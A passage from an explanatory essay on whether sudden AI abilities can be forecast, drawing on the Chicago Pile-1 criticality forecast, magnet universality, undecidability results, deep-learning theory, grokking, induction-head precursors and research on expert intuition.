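| Uranium oxide in better graphite | 1.039 | 4.1 m |
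| Uranium metal in better graphite | 1.07 | 3.1 m |

Replacing oxide with metal cut the volume needed by more than half. The physicists could therefore say exactly how much extra size a better recipe could replace, but AI researchers find it very hard to make the same calculation for compute.

Fermi recalled, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, that his colleagues tested thirty undersized piles before they planned the full-sized one. None of these piles could sustain a chain reaction, but the group could still measure what it needed by supplying neutrons from outside. The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small language models served much the same purpose.

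### Predicting the critical layer

The group built that pile, Chicago Pile-1, in October and November 1942, in layers about 10 cm thick. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre and measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This activity, *A*, rose slowly at first and then very steeply, much like the test score of an emergent ability.

They used the theory to find a better quantity to plot, *R*²/*A*, where *R* is the pile's effective radius. If *k* were exactly 1, *A* would grow as *R*², so *R*²/*A* would stay constant. With *k* above 1, *R*²/*A* must fall to zero at the size where the reaction sustains itself.

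| Layers built | Foil activity *A* (counts per minute) | *R*²/*A* | Layer at which a straight line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The last column, which is not Fermi's, extends a straight line through each row and the one before it. Since the true curve bends, the early forecasts are about seven layers too low, but they improve as the pile grows. Fermi's own curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the group stopped at layer 57.

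On 2 December they withdrew the last of the cadmium strips that had been absorbing neutrons. The effective *k* was then about 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubles roughly every 1,150 generations. A few neutrons emerge some time after an atom splits. This slowed the growth further, so the number doubled only about once a minute even though *k* had crossed a sharp threshold.

The forecast from the small blocks had been less exact. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The group had also allowed for the opposite error by building the pile inside a tent of balloon cloth, so that they could pump out the air if the reaction fell slightly short.

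Fermi concluded afterwards that the blocks had given values of *k* about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. For the mixture of materials in the finished pile, the block measurements imply a critical radius of 367 cm, and the actual radius was about 355 cm. An error of 3% is very good for a forecast of something that had never happened.

### What Fermi's group had

A forecaster of AI abilities would want the same things that made this prediction possible.

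1. A quantity that marks the new behaviour. In the pile, the neutrons keep multiplying without an outside source. In AI, the score on a named task can serve, but nobody has agreed which tasks mark human level.
2. A quantity that people can control. The physicists could add layers, and developers can add compute and data.
3. A critical value of that quantity, either derived from theory or measured in smaller systems. The condition that the effective *k* must reach 1 is a matter of arithmetic, while layer 56 came from measurements. Snell and colleagues' estimates of the loss at which an ability appears are a short-range equivalent.
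4. A stated error, so that other people can tell a near miss from a failure.
5. A prediction made before the event. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's programming scores.

A theory could meet every requirement on the list without deriving an ability from first principles. Fermi's group relied on measurement to determine *k*, rather than calculating it from the laws of nuclear physics alone, because *k* depended on details such as the brand of graphite. A useful theory of neural networks could rely just as much on measurement.

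The physicists had a number they could measure in a small system and expect to stay the same in a large one. AI forecasters have no accepted equivalent. The *k* of the endless lattice depends on the lattice's materials and their arrangement. Adding layers changes how many neutrons escape, in a way the theory describes, but doesn't change that *k*. A benchmark score is much less useful for this purpose because it changes with scale, and forecasters are trying to find out how.

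### Magnets and universality

Iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. In the simplest model of why, each atom is a small magnet that points up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, while heat knocks them out of line. Let *m* be the average alignment, which is 0 if equal numbers point each way and 1 if they all point the same way. The mean-field approximation replaces each atom's actual neighbours with the average over the whole magnet, so the average has to be consistent with itself:

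*m* = tanh(*mT*₀/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *T*₀ is the critical temperature, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Above *T*₀, the only solution is *m* = 0. Just below *T*₀, a second solution appears, and the magnet settles into it. At 1% below *T*₀ the alignment is about 17%, at 10% below it is 53%, and at half of *T*₀ it is 96%. The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large magnet, but an iron bar has so many atoms that nobody could see the difference.

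Unlike the pile, the magnet shows what physicists call universality, meaning that very different materials change in the same way near their critical points. In the mean-field model, *m* grows as the square root of the distance below *T*₀. In real magnets whose atoms can only point up or down, the power is about 0.33 instead of 0.5. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour also follows a power of about 0.33 near the temperature at which the two become indistinguishable.

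This is why physicists can learn about real materials from crude models. McKenzie notes that toy models may reveal the minimum an emergent property requires, and gives the Ising model, a grid of magnets that each point up or down, as the classic example. If abilities in neural networks were universal in this sense, a theorist could study a tiny network and apply the result to a huge one, even after developers had changed how they build and train networks.

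However, universality would not settle the scaling dispute, because it describes the form of a change but not the point at which it occurs. Nickel and iron lose their magnetism in similar ways, but nickel does so at about 355 °C, less than half iron's figure. People who argue about scaling mostly want to know how much compute human-level AI would take, and finding that out would still require measuring the critical value for each recipe.

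### Laws without explanations

A law can predict well without explaining anything. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Daniel Bernoulli explained why only in 1738, by treating a gas as particles that bounce off the walls of its container. Johannes Kepler found in 1619 that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should be about 11.9 of ours, which it is. Isaac Newton explained why Kepler's law holds in 1687.

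A law that linked compute to behaviour in the same way could be enough to settle the dispute for a particular recipe and ability. If it had correctly forecast behaviour across several thousandfold increases in compute, few people would reject its next forecast just because nobody could explain it. This is compatible with the argument's fourth premise, that forecasts rest on intuition only when there is neither a law nor a theory.

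Boyle's law becomes inaccurate outside the range of the data it was based on. At around 1,000 atmospheres, nitrogen takes up roughly twice the volume the law predicts. Someone who knew only the law would have no warning of this, but someone who knew Bernoulli's picture would expect it, because the particles themselves take up space that compression can't remove.

Kepler's law fails in a different way when applied to a new system. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule, but with a different constant. With the Sun's constant, the law predicts that Io, the innermost large moon, orbits Jupiter in about 1.3 hours, but it takes 42. Newton's theory shows that the constant depends on the mass of the central body. Changing a language model's recipe may well have a similar effect, changing the constants of the scaling law but not its form.

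Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar comparison with physics. Researchers know many regularities of deep learning, such as that more compute tends to improve performance and that models retrained on new data lose what they had learned. But these typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, also points out that AI researchers have an advantage over physicists, because a neural network is software and they already have its complete mathematical description. But that description is far too complicated to reason about.

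Theory matters most when the same data support two laws that later diverge, as with METR's trend lines and Lourie and colleagues' two transformer designs. More data of the same kind might help a little. With a theory, researchers could work out which quantities should stay fixed, and so which line to extend.

### Arguments that no such theory is possible

A missing theory may still be found, unless there is a reason why none could exist. The best candidates for such a reason come from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, though the answer may still be obvious for a particular program.

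#### Magnets that compute

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) applied this to magnets to strengthen Anderson's case that large systems have properties nobody could derive from their parts. They considered an infinite Ising grid with a repeating pattern of forces and an outside field that fixes the atoms along one edge.

Their proof turns the magnet into a computer. They designed blocks of atoms whose lowest-energy arrangement performs a logical operation, with the input along one side and the output along the opposite one. They joined these blocks so that successive strips of the grid represent successive steps of a system like the Game of Life, which can run any program. They then added large blocks that point up or down depending on whether a cell is alive, so that the magnetisation of the whole grid depends on what the program eventually does. A general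 method for calculating the magnetisation would solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists.

The theorem concerns infinite grids in their lowest-energy state, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many repeating Ising systems are solvable. They also anticipate the objection that real systems are finite and, as most scientists would agree, computable. They answer that physicists understand finite systems through ideas such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite ones. That is a fair point about how physicists think, but it doesn't make any property of a finite magnet undecidable.

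For finite grids, the obstacle is computing time. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete properties of finite ones. NP-complete problems are solvable, but every known method can take impractically long on the worst cases. Nobody has shown that forecasting an ability is one of those worst cases.

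#### The spectral gap

A theorem about quantum systems is closer to the scaling dispute because it concerns extrapolating from small systems to large ones. A material has a spectral gap if its lowest-energy state stays separated from the next one by at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the system grows. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) constructs a family of two-dimensional quantum grids, one for each possible input to a computer, in which a grid has a gap exactly when the computer eventually stops on that input. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such grid, whether there is a gap.

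If a grid's computer eventually stops, the grid seems to have no gap while it is small, but a gap suddenly appears once it reaches a certain size. That size can be arbitrarily large, and no algorithm can calculate it for every grid in the family. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that any method of extrapolating from finite sizes "must fail in general". If language models were like this, a smooth trend over many orders of magnitude would be no evidence about the next one.

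There is little reason to think they are. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial and say they do not know whether the result would survive small deviations from the exact forces they chose. A separate 2020 proof, co-written by Angelo Lucia, extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains of particles, but that version does not survive such deviations. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) show in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that adding an arbitrarily small energy cost at certain points along the chain makes the problem decidable.

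The 2020 construction uses special markers to divide the chain into segments. Each marker adds half a unit of energy, and each segment lowers the energy by very slightly more than half a unit. The whole proof depends on this difference, which shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. If each marker adds even a little more energy, long segments no longer lower the energy enough to offset their markers, and a program that stops only after a very long time has no effect on the gap. Checking chains up to a certain finite length is then enough to find out whether there is a gap.

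It is unclear whether the two-dimensional theorem is equally fragile. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia report that nobody expects such a simple change to disrupt it, because it relies on a rigid pattern of tiles rather than a single delicate balance. But training a neural network involves random starting values, shuffled data and rounding errors, and an ability that depended on an exact cancellation would be unlikely to survive them.

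#### Why finite networks are different

A trained network has a finite number of parameters, and a test has a finite number of questions and a time limit. It is therefore decidable, in Turing's sense, whether a given recipe with a given amount of compute will produce a model that passes, because training the model and giving it the test always produces an answer. Doing so may be extremely expensive.

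Today's models can operate computers, so they can run any program. This complicates such a theory, because no algorithm could predict in every case what a system like that would do with unlimited time and memory. The same is true of an ordinary laptop, but people can still find out whether a laptop can do a specific task, such as their accounts.

Without a limit on compute, the scaling claim resembles Turing's halting problem, because waiting for success at some larger scale is like watching a program that might run forever. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the claim is undecidable, and it disappears once someone sets a limit.

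#### Having to run the whole process

The more serious worry is that finding out what the model can do might take as much computation as training it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps of work. This idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence and, unlike undecidability, can apply to finite systems.

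Wolfram studied cellular automata that consist of a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1. A rule determines how each cell changes, based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complicated ones are irreducible. When Israeli and Goldenfeld examined these rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one, rule 110.

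They asked whether someone could predict the broad behaviour of an automaton without following every cell. Their method groups neighbouring cells into blocks and gives each block a simpler label. It succeeds if the labels follow a rule of their own, so that an observer can throw away the detail at the start and still predict the later labels correctly. This worked for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose an observer divides the row into groups of three cells and labels a group 1 only if all three cells are 1. The labels then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any patch of 1s shrinks from both ends until it vanishes, and the observer can calculate when it will vanish without running a simulation.

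The result is weaker for rule 110, where irreducibility is certain. Israeli and Goldenfeld found an easily predictable feature there, that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start, but they admit it is trivial. They could produce a more interesting case only by running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side and ignoring rule 110. So they showed that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that the features people care about will be predictable.

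Physicists often predict how a system will behave as a whole without tracking its parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the air of an office. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physicists can know the pressure in the room without following any of them. *Prediction* says the challenge is finding the right level of description.

The exact value of every parameter in a trained language model may well be irreducible, but the model's loss is not, because researchers predict it from much smaller runs. Abilities fall somewhere between the two. Nobody has proved that any of them is irreducible, and van Adrichem and colleagues' forecast shows that a shortcut exists for predicting performance on at least one test of school mathematics.

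## How far the theory of deep learning has come

The argument's third premise is that no accepted theory connects loss to behaviour, and even optimists accept that this is currently true. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict success, but they also write that "our understanding remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in the day-to-day training of networks. It is harder to say how much of the connection partial theories already explain. Researchers can explain why an ability appeared suddenly in a few small networks, and they have a method for forecasting when one ability will appear.

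### Learning mechanics

Simon and 13 co-authors expect a theory that resembles mechanics, the physics of how forces move objects. The theory, which they call learning mechanics, would describe how a network's parameters change during training. Researchers can record every parameter at any moment, but there are billions of them and they affect one another.

Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of result, beginning with simplified networks that have exact solutions. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training of deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only weighted sums. Such a network learns the separate components of its task one at a time. If *s* is the strength of a component in the data and *u* is how much of it the network has learned by time *t*, then for two layers and suitable starting values

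d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

*u* hardly grows while it is tiny, then rises quickly and levels off at *s*. If *u* starts at 0.001, the network learns half of a component of strength 1 by time 3.5, but takes until time 11 to learn half of a component of strength 0.25. A smooth rule therefore produces a sudden change, and theorists can calculate when it will happen. However, a network that can compute only weighted sums is no use for language, and nobody has a comparable general solution for networks that can do more.

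Other results come from studying networks with infinitely many units in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas laws for infinitely many particles. Depending on the size of its starting values, a very wide network either improves its answers during training while its internal workings barely change, or builds new internal features suited to the data.

Researchers have also found simple laws by experiment. The best known are scaling laws. Another concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current parameters. Near the bottom of a bowl with sharpness *S*, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*S*. If *S* exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots further than the last. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. When Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained image networks with plain gradient descent, sharpness rose to about 2/η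 and hovered there. As with *k* = 1 in Fermi's pile, the critical value comes from simple arithmetic, but reaching it changes only how training proceeds and gives the network no new ability.

Developers have probably gained most from the theory of hyperparameters. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate shrinks as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Theorists worked out how to rescale the starting weights and learning rates so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Developers can therefore find it with little compute in a small network and use it in a large one. People who forecast abilities have no comparable number.

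The last kind of evidence is that very different networks often end up alike. For example, as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If the similarity is real, a theory of one network may apply to many, but Simon and colleagues note that the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

All this work aims at coarse statistics, such as average loss, rather than individual behaviours. Simon and colleagues defend this aim against several objections. They argue that decades of failure don't show there is no theory to find, since the successes worth explaining are recent and major sciences usually took decades too. They concede that building up to large language models will be a "heavy lift", but think that theories of small pieces are useful in the meantime. They answer the objection that AI will understand itself before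 people do by saying that people will more likely work on the problem together with AI. That is a guess, and systems that already carry out research projects could prove it wrong.

Their reply to another objection matters more for the scaling dispute. Critics care about a model's high-level behaviour and say that a theory of parameters and gradients is too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues agree that behaviour is important. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research into the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from the study of capabilities and goals.

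Their list of open problems fits this division. They name ten that they expect the theory to solve within a decade, including how to describe the structure of natural data and how to define the features a network learns. None of the ten is about predicting when a network will gain a particular ability. The closest is predicting the exponents of scaling laws before training anything, but even a complete solution would predict only loss.

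Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, claim to have partly solved the exponent problem. They also offer a mathematical theory of emergence, but they use the word in an unusual sense. They say that intelligence emerges if performance settles towards a definite value as the amount of data, the number of parameters and the number of training steps all grow without limit. Designs like GPT-2 meet this standard, but designs like GPT-1 don't. The definition may be a useful test of whether a design stays stable as developers add layers, but nobody could use it to work out how large a model must be to add numbers.

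### Skills learned in order of frequency

Two theories from 2023 try to connect loss with abilities directly. In the first, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a sequence of numbers. The network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful pieces first. A smooth scaling law then follows in four steps:

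1. Number the skills from the most to the least used, and assume that the share of predictions that need skill *k* is proportional to 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹.
2. Assume that the model's loss on a prediction is *b* if it lacks the necessary skill and a smaller number *a* if it has it.
3. A model with the first *n* skills then suffers the extra loss *b* − *a* on every prediction that needs a later skill. Adding up the shares of all the later skills gives a total roughly proportional to 1/*n*ᵅ.
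4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size *N*, so the loss is *a* plus a term that shrinks as 1/*N*ᵅ.

This has the same form as the parameter term in the usual scaling law, with *a* as the minimum loss. The network learns each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the average loss falls smoothly. The theory also relates the exponents for parameters and data, which researchers normally fit separately. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn any skill, and the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1). Hoffmann and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of about 0.25, and they measured 0.28. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

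They first tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows the mechanism can work on data built to suit it. Even then, the loss fell faster during training than the theory predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

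*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern more generally. The quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper also proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. That seems closer to published results, although the Domino model doesn't fully describe scaling either.

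The pattern is less clear in real language than in the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a public series of language models, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can account for this if most predictions draw on many skills, but the same data would also fit a theory without discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and warn that some of the apparent drops could be noise.

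They also tried to find the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that pulled its parameters in similar directions. In one group, every token continued a numerical sequence. Based on the scaling exponent, they expected group sizes to follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

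That agreement is weak evidence. The same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial puzzles, where the true power was −1.4. The measurement for language is also compatible with −1.34, the value implied by Hoffmann's exponent, which comes from other models and a formula with a separate floor.

If the theory is right, a forecaster could predict when a model will gain a skill by estimating how often the skill helps to predict the training text. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs 10,000 examples to learn a skill. It would learn a skill that helps with one token in a million after 10 billion tokens, and one that helps with one token in a billion after 10 trillion. Researchers can count how often a body of text continues a number sequence, but they can't yet count the places where skill at designing experiments would help to predict the next word. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement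 learning, in which developers choose the problems and can make a skill that is rare in text common in training.

### Skills in combination

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take scaling laws as given and ask what a falling loss implies about skills. They first ask how a tiny drop in loss can bring a large change in behaviour. Their answer is that most of the loss is the floor, and only the excess above it reflects a model's mistakes. A tenfold increase in both parameters and text cuts that excess roughly in half.

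An old example shows what Arora and Goyal mean by a misunderstanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" means the councilmen, so if a model gives councilmen and demonstrators equal probability, its entire loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence is excess. Arora and Goyal assume that questions of this kind can capture nearly all of a model's excess loss. They also assume that each piece of text calls for several skills drawn at random from a very large set. In this example, the reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow "because" and know something about town councils.

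Suppose a model fails on a tenth of all texts. Each text combines skills at random, so any large set of texts involves many skills. The failures therefore can't all fall on the same few skills, and only a limited share of skills can fail often. If each text needs eight skills, the theorem implies that at least 80% of skills work in at least about 69% of the texts that need them, whichever texts the model fails on.

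The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. If the texts are joined in pairs, each double text needs sixteen skills, which form eight random pairs. A double text counts as a failure if either half does, so the failure rate roughly doubles. If scaling has halved the excess loss, the failure rate returns to its original level, and the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs.

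Scaling up tenfold therefore makes a model as competent at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. A hundredfold increase does the same for groups of four, and a thousandfold for groups of eight. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 10³² ways to pick eight in order. The training text in Arora and Goyal's example has only 10¹³ tokens, so the model can't have seen more than a minute fraction of the combinations it handles. This is a good argument against the suspicion that language models only repeat what they have read, provided that skills mix at random.

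Arora and Goyal's own test was informal. They asked chatbots to illustrate several skills at once in a couple of lines, and found that the chatbots did worse when the list included harder or rarer skills. In their printed example, to show "simple understanding of physics", the chatbot mentions a sunset and explains that sunsets involve the rotation of the Earth. Arora and Goyal left a thorough evaluation to later work.

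Arora and Goyal's theory is of little use for predicting whether a network will have a particular ability. It guarantees competence at most skills but doesn't identify which ones, and the guarantee applies only to text like the training text. Arora and Goyal also say they can't predict how fast the loss will fall within a specialised area such as mathematics. In both their theory and that of Michaud and colleagues, a network tends to learn common skills before rare ones. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns each skill all at once, while in Arora and Goyal's theory skills improve gradually.

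### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples, appears to learn nothing more for thousands of steps, and then suddenly starts getting new examples right. Alethea Power and colleagues named this "grokking" in 2022. A year later Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in detail one case of it, in a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours.

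They worked out the trained network's method from its parameters. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with standard trigonometric identities. On a clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° past a full circle, so the hand points to two.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at each saved stage of training. These progress measures improved gradually while the network still failed on new examples. Its score on them jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

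A developer who watched that growth as it happened could have expected the jump. But Nanda and colleagues derived the measures from the finished network, so someone had to observe the ability and analyze how the network produced it before anyone knew what to measure.

### Induction heads

Language models offer a similar case in their ability to copy from context. If a story has mentioned Dorothea Quill once, a good model that reads "Dorothea" again will predict that "Quill" comes next, even if the name appears nowhere in its training text. Researchers know of an internal change that comes before this ability and can be used to forecast it.

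If "Dorothea Quill" appears early in a text, a transformer can predict "Quill" the next time "Dorothea" appears, mainly by using two attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information forward from earlier tokens. A previous-token head in one layer labels every token with the token before it. In a later layer, an induction head finds the token labelled "Dorothea", which is "Quill", and predicts it again. Because the second head uses the first one's labels, a transformer with only one layer can't form this circuit. Catherine Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly during training.

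Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox (2025) use choices made before training to predict when the transition happens. Howe (2026) writes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that their equation uses the batch size (how much text the network processes before each update), the context length and the statistics of neighbouring words. Howe checked five public Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 410 million parameters but share the same batch size and context length. All five acquired the ability after about 2.1 billion tokens of training.

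That fits the equation, but the check is coarse. The previous public snapshot of each model was taken after 1.07 billion tokens of training, so differences of less than a factor of two would not show. At that snapshot, the score for previous-token heads was already 0.37, about ten times its usual starting level, while the induction score was only 0.019. By the next snapshot, the induction score had reached 0.93.

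### Howe's forecasts

An equation based on the training settings predicts the same timing for every run with those settings, but the actual timing varies because each run starts from different random parameters. Howe's single-author preprint from July 2026 tries to predict the timing of individual runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language in which some sequences recur. The models learned to copy from context after 5,650 to 7,400 steps.

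The forecasting rule is triggered when the score for previous-token heads reaches 0.10. Runs crossed this threshold in nearly the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

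After calibrating the forecast on half the runs, Howe predicted a 300-step window in which each of the remaining 15 runs would gain the ability, and all 15 did. Without the precursor, the best forecast would have been the full range of 1,750 steps.

As Nguyen points out, successes in AI usually come from exploratory experiments rather than from confirming predictions. Howe, by contrast, publicly fixed the rule before running blind tests under new conditions. The study also includes blocked runs, in which the ability could not develop because the language had no repetition or the network had only one layer, so any alarm on them would be false.

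| Conditions | Runs inside the forecast window | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| "Trap" language, precursor alone | No window given | 10 of 10 |
| "Trap" language, combined signal | No window given | 0 of 10 |

Howe designed the trap language to make the rule fail. In the original language, looking at the previous token helps only if sequences repeat. In the trap language it also helps with ordinary prediction, so networks form previous-token heads whether or not they can learn to copy from context. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. Previous-token heads are therefore evidence of a coming ability to copy only when they don't help the network in any other way.

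Howe repaired the rule by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment. The combined signal put the ten unblocked runs in exactly the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Across the whole study, the properly combined rule gave no false alarms on 33 blocked runs. Howe calls that rate "certified", which is a strong word for so few runs, since a true false-alarm rate as high as 9% could produce the same result.

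The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training procedure. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Howe then looked back over 80 runs and found that the signal typically came about 84% of the way to the ability, whatever the conditions. Howe's new rule therefore places the ability at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the signal. The rule passed a final blind test on all five runs with a new learning rate, but this test was easier than the earlier ones. For a signal at step 5,500, the new window is 1,375 steps wide, more than four times the original 300.

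Howe's experiments on grokking suggest that monitors generally work less well when the training method changes. Over 466 runs, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms under ordinary conditions gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. It lost this advance warning when the training method changed, because the change disrupted the features that had prevented false alarms. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up test showed that it was largely detecting the experimenter's intervention.

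Reporting failures like these makes the study more credible. Howe's own records of what was predicted in advance are public, but no outside body held them. The language-model forecasts all concern one ability, in networks that are tiny by current standards. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so repeating them independently would cost very little.

### Abilities without a known precursor

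Howe's result weakens any claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle, but it doesn't refute the third premise. Nobody derived the 84% figure from a theory, and Howe describes the reason for it as an open question. Like Hu and colleagues' predictor of test scores, the forecast also comes too late to help much in settling the scaling dispute, because by the time the signal appears, the developer has paid for most of the compute needed to reach the ability.

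Howe doesn't claim that the method works for the largest models. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and a company that trains one enormous model has no blocked copies to count false alarms on. The trap language shows why the copies matter. Without them, a developer could mistake a mechanism that serves another purpose for the start of a dangerous skill.

As with forecasts of test scores, researchers first have to name the ability, but here they also have to find its precursor. They found the precursor of induction by studying models that could already copy from context, and Nanda and colleagues likewise needed a network that could already add. If no existing model has an ability, researchers have no working mechanism to take apart and trace back to its first signs.

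## When an expert's intuition is evidence

For most of the abilities that separate today's systems from human-level ones, forecasters have no law, theory or known precursor. The argument's fourth premise is that their forecasts must therefore rest on intuition. The fifth is that an intuition gives no reason for belief to anyone who doesn't share it. But people act on other people's intuitions every day, often sensibly. If an experienced nurse thinks a baby is about to fall seriously ill, a doctor is wise to listen, even if the nurse can't explain why.

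### What makes a hunch reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began work on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had built his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked. They found that they agreed on most of their conclusions.

Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews. Most thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. He and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders had learned which patterns mattered over more than ten years of fighting fires. Chess masters also work from familiar patterns, and know an estimated 50,000 to 100,000. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who helped produce that estimate, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

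Nurses in a neonatal unit could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An intuition can therefore contain information that nobody has written down.

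Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to offer clues to what will happen and they get enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those clues. The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but still learns to recognise favourable bets.

The intuitions of political experts who forecast events years ahead are much less reliable. Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, collected such experts' forecasts for some 15 years and found that they did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, because chance events can change history in ways nobody can predict. For example, the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

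People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

People can't tell whether an intuition is skilled from how sure they feel. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Skill in one part of a job doesn't guarantee skill in another. Auditors who are good at judging figures for unpaid bills can be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

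### Three judgements about AI

AI researchers make three kinds of forecast that bear on the scaling dispute, and they get far more chances to learn from some than from others. The case counts below are rough estimates.

| Judgement | When the answer arrives | Cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change to the training will help | Days or weeks | Hundreds with small models, very few with the largest |
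| Which tests AI will pass within a year | Up to a year | A few dozen |
| Whether a recipe can reach human level | Unknown | None that everyone accepts |

A researcher who filters the training text differently can often see within days whether the loss has fallen. Over several years, this starts to resemble the experience of a firefighter or a nurse. However, most of the feedback comes from small models, and nobody gets to practise on hundreds of the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues have pointed out that a method that does worse than others in small experiments may do better in large ones.

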